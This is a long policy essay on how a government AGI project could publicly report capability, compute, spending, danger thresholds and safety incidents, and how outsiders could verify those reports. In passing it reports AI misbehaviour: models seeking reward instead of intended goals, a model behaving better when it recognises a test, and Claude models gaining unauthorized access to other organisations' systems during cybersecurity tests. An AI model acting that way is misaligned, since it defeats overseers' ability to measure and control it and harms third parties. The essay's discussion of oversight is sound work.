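Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4 and the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model would score lower on both measures. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2 and its loss about 0.69.

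In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), disclosed the losses of the company's models and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He thinks developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has kept tracking progress while many tests have become obsolete.

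OpenAI has measured perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The published figures were measured on internal code that the company kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematics problems when it reached about 0.76, a seemingly small fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A citizen who read that a secret model had reached a loss of 0.70 would therefore have little idea what it could do.

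Specialists learned much more. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from the later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, combined the chart with public remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and reports that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining. gw hypothesised that OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used computing power it already had for several larger runs. Nobody has confirmed this history, but it is detailed for one inferred from 13 numbers and some press coverage.

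The trend is hard to interpret. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's scores on composite indexes did not speed up to match. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers later suggested that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which a test of single-token predictions would miss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI concedes that its set of unseen code is small, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

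### Perplexity as a limit

A week after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out the case, and Constantin (2026) summarizes its two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. They did not propose a number for that limit, and they did not say who would check compliance or what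 would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's losses too. He called perplexity an excellent research tool but objected to it as the basis for a limit. 机器之心 gives his figures, including scores on Anthropic's version of the composite index:

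| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Readers can't compare the two companies' losses, because each company uses its own private code. Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean its models predict text three times as well.

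Kaplan's first objection was that perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The legal scholar Caputo had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that rules based on the scale of pretraining would weaken as companies turned to other methods.

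Kaplan also thinks that perplexity is easy to game. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing the last steps of pretraining, by training partly toward a different goal, or by leaving the test text in a format the model doesn't expect. These changes wouldn't necessarily make the finished model worse, and customers don't pay for a low loss. By contrast, a company could lower its score on a composite index only by selling a worse product or lying.

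His last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to use more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training exercises with rewards, and a badly designed one can teach a model to seek the reward instead of doing what people want. As evidence, he published misbehavior scores from automated tests of four models that had gone through post-training at the same time. The scores fell as the pretrained models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

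This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly admits. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which could explain its good behavior. He also concedes that stronger pretraining carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor.

A state AGI project that published its perplexity without accepting a limit on it would have less reason to distort its training than one bound by a limit, but the figure would still miss much of what the finished models could do. It would also do little to reassure a rival, who would know that the project could easily make its perplexity look worse. Adding an index score would correct for what perplexity misses, but rivals could then compare the two and see how much the project had gained after pretraining. If GPT-4o and o3 had been secret models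 in 2025, a rival who saw both figures for each model would have known to look for the breakthrough in the later stages. A composite index alone is probably the better choice, because it measures the finished model without showing how much each stage contributed.

### Google DeepMind's trend without a method

Google DeepMind has published a capability trend without the method behind it. In October 2026 it reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

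A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements may be true. Research might be getting harder, for example, so that AI's help only keeps progress steady, or the help might have grown since October. Outsiders can't tell without knowing which tests the index contains and how the company weights them.

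Whether progress looks steady depends on the scale. Suppose a model can finish tasks of one hour in the first year, then two, four and eight hours in the following years. On a graph of hours, progress accelerates. If the index counts doublings, its values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the same progress makes a straight line. A state AGI project could truthfully report steady progress on the second scale even though task length grew faster each year, so the public would need to know which scale it used.

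However, an open method doesn't show what caused a change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. A government that saw the first explanation as a sign of an intelligence explosion would react very differently to the second.

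### What a high score can hide

A single high score can conceal how often a model fails, because the result depends on how the testers count attempts. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 60% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. With five attempts, it will succeed at least once 99% of the time, but it will succeed on all five only 8% of the time. The 99% is the more useful figure for mathematics, where someone can check the answers and keep a correct one. It is also the right figure for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, because a criminal can keep trying. The 8% is more useful to citizens deciding whether to trust the model with an air traffic system. A project that publishes a score should therefore state how many attempts the model had.

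A model may also behave differently when it identifies a situation as a likely test, as Fable 5.2 may have done in Anthropic's automated tests. If a state AGI project announced that its model misbehaved in only 1% of tests, readers therefore couldn't assume the same rate in ordinary use. The project could at least publish how often the model identified a likely test, which would reveal nothing about how to build the model.

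Outsiders could judge a score better if they could read the questions, but publishing them spoils the test. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a later model may have memorized the answers. OpenAI's perplexity figures would have the same problem if the company released the code it tests on. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. Outside researchers could find the faulty questions in MMLU only because the test was public. A project could publish most questions when it retires them, though it would have to keep the ones about weapons secret for as long as they were dangerous.

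### What a threshold statement reveals

Some developers set danger thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. One example is the ability to give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. A statement of whether a model has crossed such a threshold is the least detailed capability figure, and it may be the most useful one for many citizens.

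A developer cannot always say whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened security because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That wording could describe a model just below the threshold or one well past it. It is honest if the tests are inconclusive, but a project could also use it for years to avoid reporting a clear result.

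How much a rival learns depends on what it expected. If it thought there was a 20% chance that the project had crossed a threshold, confirmation would give the rival 2.3 bits of information, and a denial 0.3 bits. Confirmation would also show that the ability was achievable, and the case of GPT-3 suggests that knowing this can matter more to a well-equipped rival than instructions do. This is a bigger concern for a threshold such as automating AI research than for one about biological weapons, because the rival probably has state scientists who know more about such weapons than the model would tell a novice.

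A criminal would learn from the statement which model to try to access. If the public can use the model, the statement could encourage attempts to get around its safeguards, though criminals can also test the model themselves. If only the project's staff can use it, the statement helps a criminal very little, because stealing the weights would usually take the resources of a state. The statement should still leave out which step of making a weapon the model helps with most, since a criminal would learn from that what to ask.

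If a project announces only good news, outsiders can infer bad news when the announcements stop, just as they can infer that a secret program exists when a government stops denying it. The project would need to commit to reporting on a fixed date, whether the news is good or bad.

### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were stronger than anything they sold. Citizens might reasonably want a state AGI project to express such a gap in months, which are easier to understand than points on an index. The conversion is simple division, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress:

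| Gap between the November internal model and the best released one | At a slower rate | At a faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 6.9 index points | 5.9 months (14 points a year) | 2.9 months (29 points a year) |
| OpenAI: 0.029 in loss | 16 months (0.022 a year) | 2.2 months (0.156 a year) |

The slower rate for Anthropic is Epoch's trend for the best models from all companies, and the faster one is dprkay's reading of the trend for Anthropic's models alone. OpenAI's rates are from before and after the bend that Cotra and Denain found. The recent rates are probably better guides to the present, but a project could choose a rate to make its lead look larger or smaller.

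A better method uses dates instead of the trend. A project could report when it first had an internal model at least as good as today's best public model. Anthropic had an internal model in September that scored 181.8, above Fable 5.2's 179.4, so by early December it had been ahead of its own public models for more than two months. This method gives a minimum for the lead without requiring a guess about how fast public models will improve.

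Both models would need the same tests under the same conditions. Kaplan's comparisons between companies don't meet this standard, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public setup. The measure also has to cover the whole of training, as the August internal model shows. Its loss of 0.238 almost matched Fable 5.2's, but it scored 3.6 points lower on the index.

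A state AGI project that released nothing could compare its models with the best public model from any company. Publishing the comparison a year late would reduce the risk of a race if the lead had been only a few months, because public models would probably have reached the same level by then. Citizens would still learn how far ahead the government had been.

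## What could a state AGI project publish each year?

A yearly public statement would include a one-line comparison with public models. The rest of its contents depends on how much secrecy the project needs, and people who have planned for such projects disagree about that.

### From total openness to sealed sites

*AI 2040*, the scenario in which Washington and Beijing agree to avoid a race to superintelligence, compares four arrangements for AI research. Its writers also guessed how much algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, would leak under each:

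| Arrangement | What leaves the research sites | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total openness | Nearly all code, methods and results | 67% |
| Filtered reports | Redacted reports, weights bound for other secure data centers, and the researchers themselves | 47% |
| Sealed sites | Weights bound for other secure data centers | 14% |
| Halt | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | No new progress to leak |

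The writers prefer total openness, under which outsiders could buy computing time at the research sites and experiment on the newest models, as the developers do. The weights and a few other things, including some of the training data, would stay hidden even from the researchers. To protect the weights, the sites would be limited to sending out about a megabyte a second, and a copy of everything they sent would be public. At that rate, the 2.8 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 would take 32 days to copy, even if nobody else used the connection.

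They accept the leakage because they worry more about bad regulation than about hidden projects. If only governments and AI companies can see the evidence, officials have to take technical advice from people with a stake in the answer. Under total openness, any scientist could challenge a company's argument that its model is safe. Companies would also gain little from a risky new technique, because competitors would see it immediately. But developers might avoid tests whose results could embarrass them.

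The percentages are very rough and come from people who say they aren't security experts, but the reasoning behind them is more useful. Filtering the reports reduces the leakage by less than a third, because researchers still know the methods when they go home. Sealing the researchers in reduces it much further, but then everyone else has to trust the few auditors inside. If people are the main source of leaks, publishing a page of totals each year would add very little to what a rival learns from a project whose staff come and go.

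Total openness makes some sense in *AI 2040* because both countries open their research and inspect each other's data centers. Without such a deal, a state AGI project that published its methods would give them to its rivals and get nothing in return, so filtered reports are more realistic.

In a reply to the plan on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes how filtering limited METR's report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. METR had to justify in advance why each fact it wanted to publish was relevant. It couldn't ask open questions, such as how a company trained its models, and the companies could redact their answers. A friend of the writer compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints. The writer would prefer total openness but expects the world to settle for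 outside audits, since openness would destroy much of the companies' most valuable property and much of the American lead. A fixed list of yearly figures would have the same weakness as METR's questionnaire, so someone outside the project should be able to add to it.

### The security-first plan

For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), of the company Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the United States could run a national project. They concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, so advances there may help China before they help the US government. They recommend securing the research before speeding it up, and using offensive operations to slow China down. The public copy of their plan is redacted, and the redactions have random lengths so that readers can't tell how much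 is missing.

The plan leaves room for some disclosure. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the United States couldn't hide the project's energy use, so China would know about the project from the start. Harris and Harris also want the government to commit to "as much transparency and oversight as we can", because they think democratic control would help it win allies. But they would keep information about major decisions within a small group. They would presumably prefer a statement about who supervises the project to one about its models' progress.

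Their funding ideas are a good argument for publishing the spending. They expect a national project to cost significantly more than $300 billion a year, and would let private investors share in the profits. They also want "no-year" funding, which stays available after the fiscal year ends, and they acknowledge that this gives up some of Congress's control over the budget. Congress would then have a greater need for a yearly account of the spending, including the private money.

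### Two proposals in between

Hastings-Woodhouse would keep most reporting inside the project but describes one existing way for information to reach the public. The Defense Department's inspector general looks for waste and danger in the department's programs. The defense secretary sends the findings to Congress twice a year and must publish them within 60 days, except for material that would threaten national security. These reports could cover a state AGI project if it took the form of a defense contract. Because few inspectors understand AI, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing a special inspector general for the project. That would help, but readers couldn't use the reports to compare the project's size from one year to the next, because inspectors write about the problems they find.

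In the AI Futures Project's case against secret training, Kokotajlo asks for much more. Once a developer's models reached a set level on certain tests, the developer would publish its best internal scores on every important measure of capability. It would also publish its argument that the models are safe and let employees criticize that argument in public without clearance. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it used internally.

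Access on that scale would end most secrecy about what the models can do. If each of 10,000 researchers had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting to a foreign government, there would be only about a one in 22,000 chance that none of them did. The project would therefore lose very little by also publishing its scores. A government that refused such access could keep its capability figures secret for longer, but citizens would have hardly any other way to learn what it had built.

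### What companies already have to report

California requires private developers to disclose some of what a state AGI project might. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These are its main duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, along with the state's own yearly report:

| Information | Who receives it | When |
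|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, including how the company sets danger thresholds | The public | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days |
| Summary of risk assessments for a new model | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of risks from using models internally | The state's emergency office, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency office | Within 15 days |
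| Anonymized totals of incidents | The legislature and governor | Yearly from 2027 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

A state AGI project could divide its reporting the same way, giving details to cleared officials and publishing totals. It could also copy the redaction rule. A company that removes information from a published document must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

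Other parts of the law would work badly for a state project. CalMatters (2025) points out that the yearly report won't identify which models were involved in the incidents. That protects companies only because the report combines incidents from several of them. If the report covered a single state project, readers would know that every incident in the totals involved that project.

The definition of an incident is also too narrow. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A project using these definitions could truthfully report no incidents in a year when someone stole the weights of its best model.

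The law would hardly affect a federal project. The public summary is due when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model used only by the project's staff would not need one. A government project might also have no revenue. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. MultiState (2025) compared the bill with the final version of California's before it was signed. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose information directly to regulators, whereas California makes similar information public. The European act exempts AI systems used only for military,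 defense or national security purposes.

Several bills in Congress would create federal duties. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Another House bill, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced AI, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also override state laws.

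By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Congress could also override California's law and end the reporting duties it imposes, without placing any on the government's own project.

### A sample statement

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** They describe a fairly small project, with about one gigawatt of computers. The project publishes the statement on January 31, 2031. It covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2030, except for two lines that describe the year before.

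| Line | Invented entry | Precision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $38.4 billion, including $11.2 billion of private money | Nearest $0.1 billion | 4 months |
| Staff | 2,500 to 2,999 | Band of 500 | 4 months |
| Total compute | 10^28 to 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP | Half a power of ten | 4 months |
| Share of compute used for safety work | 10% | Nearest 5 percentage points | 4 months |
| Largest training run | 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP | A whole power of ten | 16 months |
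| Lead over the best public model | 3 to 6 months | Band of 3 months | 16 months |
| Thresholds crossed | Biological weapons: yes. Cyberattacks: cannot rule out. Automated AI research: no. | One of three answers for each | None |
| Safety incidents | 14, of which 2 were serious | Exact | 4 months |
| Government bodies with access | 6 that use the models and 4 that oversee the project, all named | Full list | None |

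Each line has a different purpose and risk:

| Line | Reason for release | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Taxpayers and legislators can argue about the cost | A large rise tells rivals about priorities |
| Staff | Shows how many people control the work | Changes may reveal that AI is replacing researchers |
| Total compute | Shows the project's real scale | Rivals may try to match it |
| Share for safety work | Lets outsiders check a promise | The project may relabel ordinary work as safety |
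| Largest training run | Shows whether the project is moving to much larger models | Rivals may compare it with capability to estimate better methods |
| Lead over public models | Tells citizens how much more the government has than they do | Rivals may race harder |
| Thresholds crossed | Warns of specific dangers | Thieves learn that the model is worth stealing |
| Safety incidents | Shows whether control is getting better or worse | Staff may avoid reporting |
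| Bodies with access | Reveals new uses, such as policing | Spies learn which agencies to approach |

The staff figure should include contractors with access to the models. If compute tripled while the staff shrank, the project might be handing its research to AI systems. A rival would notice this, but so would citizens, who might otherwise have no sign that a very small group was running the project.

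Total compute should cover every site, including secret ones. Readers might then infer that secret sites exist, but a total that omitted them would let the project expand without the public knowing.

The published figures include the share for safety work because promises about it are easy to make. Harris and Harris point out that, judging by the departures of senior staff, OpenAI had not kept its commitment to give significant computing power to research on controlling superintelligence. Outsiders had to infer this because OpenAI didn't publish a yearly figure. A state AGI project would need a written definition of safety work, preferably from someone who doesn't run the project, because otherwise the easiest way to raise the share would be to change what counts as safety work.

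The band for the largest training run is deliberately wide. Outsiders who had already estimated the run's size from the project's buildings would learn little more than that it used less than 10^28 FLOP. A rival that compared the band with the project's lead could suspect that the project had better methods, but couldn't estimate the compute they saved more precisely than to within a factor of ten. A narrower band would mainly help the rival, because few citizens care whether a run used 3 or 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

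The project should publish its incident count, including near misses as well as harm, and its counting rules. The total will probably rise at first as staff learn to report more, which critics may mistake for declining safety. Counting serious cases separately helps, since staff are less likely to overlook those.

### Lines to leave out

The project should not publish a breakdown of compute by stage of training, because it would show rivals where to look for improvements. The breakdown would also show whether the project was shifting toward methods that some researchers consider more dangerous, but the project's board, which would have technical experts, can read it in private. The project should also withhold its effective compute, which would reveal how much its methods had improved.

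The statement should also omit the number of break-ins the project detected, although the public has a strong interest in it. If a foreign service copied the weights in March and the January statement reported no thefts, the thieves would know that nobody had noticed and could safely use the same route again. If the statement reported one theft, they would know to close down the operation before investigators traced it. Congress should get the number promptly in closed session, and the public could get it several years later.

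The project should also withhold the planned size and date of its next large training run, because the date would help a saboteur more than any other figure. Voters would still like some warning before the project attempts a much larger run, and a published budget request would give them some without revealing when the run would start.

### Who would sign it, and under what law

The act of Congress that created the project should require the statement, set its publication date and list the figures it must include. It should also declassify those figures automatically, so that officials couldn't withhold them as easily as they have withheld the warhead count. The president could withhold a figure by giving Congress a written reason, but the published statement would have to show that the figure was missing and describe the reason in general terms, as California requires for redactions.

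The project's director should sign the whole statement. If the Energy Department owned the project, the energy secretary should sign too. Harris and Harris think that department is the most likely choice for a single owner. A special inspector general would sign to confirm that the figures followed the counting rules. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would sign the line on thresholds, because judging the tests takes knowledge that an auditor may not have.

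These signers would need to talk to the researchers directly. Harris and Harris report that some AI companies use their policy teams to filter what the government hears, and a state project's managers could do the same to its inspector general. The penalties would also have to differ from California's, because fining a government project would only move public money between accounts. The act should instead make individual officials liable for statements they know to be false.

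Congress should review the list of lines every two years, and the board and the inspector general should be able to propose new ones. Techniques change, so a list written in 2026 might omit the figure that matters most in 2030. Compute, for example, may become an even worse measure of danger than it is now.

### Announcing a threshold between statements

If a model crossed a danger threshold in February, the public would not read about it in the yearly statement until the following January. Kokotajlo guesses that AI companies typically announce a major new capability three to nine months after they first have it, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer. When AI can improve AI, a delay of even a few months could matter a great deal.

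The project should tell cleared members of Congress and the board within 24 hours when a model crosses any threshold. How soon it tells the public should depend on the threshold. If a model can automate most AI research or evade its developers' control, the project should announce it in a short public notice at the end of that quarter. It should publish the notice every quarter, even when nothing has changed, so that no one can infer anything from whether a notice appears. The public would wait three months at most, and a rival would learn the quarter of the crossing but not the date.

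Announcing automated research would probably help a rival more than announcing any other threshold. But once research is automated, a few people could gain enormous power with hardly any staff who might object, so this is the worst threshold to keep from citizens.

The project could usually wait until its yearly statement to announce thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattacks, as long as only its staff could use the model. It should announce them before giving anyone else access, since outsiders would then face the risk of misuse.

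The only exception should be for security. If the weights of a new model were not yet well protected, the board could postpone a quarterly announcement by a supermajority vote, but only once and only for three months, and the next notice would have to disclose the delay. In an emergency, such as a model escaping onto outside computers, the project should warn the public as soon as people could act to protect themselves, without waiting for the next quarterly announcement.

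## How could outsiders tell whether the figures are true?

Signatures on a yearly statement would show who was to blame for a false figure, but they wouldn't help readers tell whether a figure was false. A government could invent a total, though it is probably more likely to publish a true figure that misleads, for example by leaving out an awkward site or by defining a "serious" incident so narrowly that hardly anything qualifies. Readers can't see the records that would expose this.

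At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew from classified information that the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. The public learned the truth three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

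Someone checking a secret program can compare the public statement with the secret record, as Wyden could, or compare the record with what the program actually did, but few checks include both comparisons.

### What outsiders can check alone

Outsiders can check the figures without the project's records by estimating how much computing its sites could do. A one-gigawatt site full of current Nvidia chips could perform roughly 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. If a project with one such site reported 10^27 FLOP for the year, it would be either lying or leaving most of its chips idle. If it reported 10^29, it would need three or four additional, undetected sites of that size.

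But even an outsider who knew the exact total would need someone inside the project to find out whether 10% of it went to safety work, or whether there were 14 safety incidents or 40.

### Cleared inspectors

An inspector with a security clearance could read the secret record and certify that the public text summarizes it fairly. AI companies already use a similar arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Anthropic therefore lets outside evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. In October 2026, it began giving a team from the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's.

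The best test of this arrangement so far concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August with some passages removed. Anthropic gave a rating of "low" to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page report.

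Three METR researchers read the internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

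Someone who read only the public version would have thought too highly of Anthropic's monitoring. That version includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its models at work, with a section on limitations. But the reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these made them think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The blogger thezvi, who had only the public text, took comfort from it in *Anthropic Risk Report* only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

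The withheld examples did not change the rating, but they affect how long readers should rely on it. If risk is low because monitoring is good, it may stay low when the next model arrives, but if it is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve. A state AGI project could mislead the public in the same way even if all its published figures were true.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could tell whether the public version represented it fairly, but not whether the internal report itself was accurate. Anthropic also had the right to redact or veto their review. To its credit, it redacted nothing, but a state project shouldn't have those powers. An inspector who finds a statement misleading needs a legal right, which Wyden lacked in 2013, to publish at least that finding without the secret evidence for it.

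### More access, less to show

METR's next reviewers saw more but could publish less of what they saw. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they had extensive access to private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reviewers could still publish their main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

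In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People with good access to the same evidence can thus disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. An inspector should be able to publish a dissent beside the project's own answer, because readers who saw only the project's "no" wouldn't know about the disagreement.

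Reviewers can also find a summary fair but its reasoning weak. METR (2026) judged in March that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but disputed parts of the argument. A certificate that a text is a "fair summary" covers only the evidence, so it doesn't mean the reviewers accept the conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the public should rely on certificates. AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone can easily verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor's verdict is therefore one more opinion, and outside scientists can't improve the methods behind it if they can't see them. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to certifying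 that a project spent $38.4 billion or used 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, since accountants and engineers know how to count both.

### What inspectors miss

Even simple counts can be wrong without anyone lying. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, in a set that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

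An inspector who checked the July figure by reading the files on the three known incidents would have approved it. Missing entries are much harder to find than false ones, because nothing in the record points to them. Inspectors therefore need to search the raw logs themselves, or at least choose which logs the project searches. In this case, having to prepare the records for an outsider exposed the gap before the outsider saw them.

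Inspectors do catch smaller errors. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one, which matters when the sample is small. METR still accepted the report's conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A state project's inspector should also be free to run tests instead of only reading about them.

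Independent inspection is harder to arrange for a state than for a company. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include owning no equity in the company they evaluate. A government inspector could meet that condition and still depend on the project's parent department for a salary, a security clearance and a next job. Congress could reduce this dependence by giving the inspector a fixed term and a separate budget, and by making it hard for the department to revoke the clearance.

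### Sealed commitments

A project could also ensure that any later change to its record would be noticed. In a *sealed commitment*, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the full record now and the record itself years later. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file that gives the same string.

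Suppose a project announces that it used between 10^28 and 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030. It also publishes the SHA-256 fingerprint of a secret record that gives the exact figure, 1.4 × 10^28. In 2036 an official who wants the project's later growth to look slower changes the record to 2.9 × 10^28. Both numbers lie within the published band, so the band can't expose the change. But when the project releases the record in 2041, anyone can compute its fingerprint and see that it doesn't match the published one.

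If the official had entered 2.9 × 10^28 in the first place, the fingerprint would still match. A commitment proves only that the record hasn't changed, not that it was accurate or complete, so this test would not have caught the FBI's unlogged searches.

The record must also include a long random number, so that a rival can't find the figure by guessing. If the sealed file held only a two-digit figure within the band, there would be 23 possibilities, from 1.0 × 10^28 to 3.2 × 10^28. The rival could compute the fingerprint of each and see which one matched.

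One fingerprint can cover many entries and still let the project reveal them one at a time. The project computes a fingerprint for each entry, then a new fingerprint for each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until one remains. To prove later that an entry was one of 1,024, it needs to reveal only that entry, its random number and ten other fingerprints. It could show a court its spending, for example, while keeping the size of its models secret.

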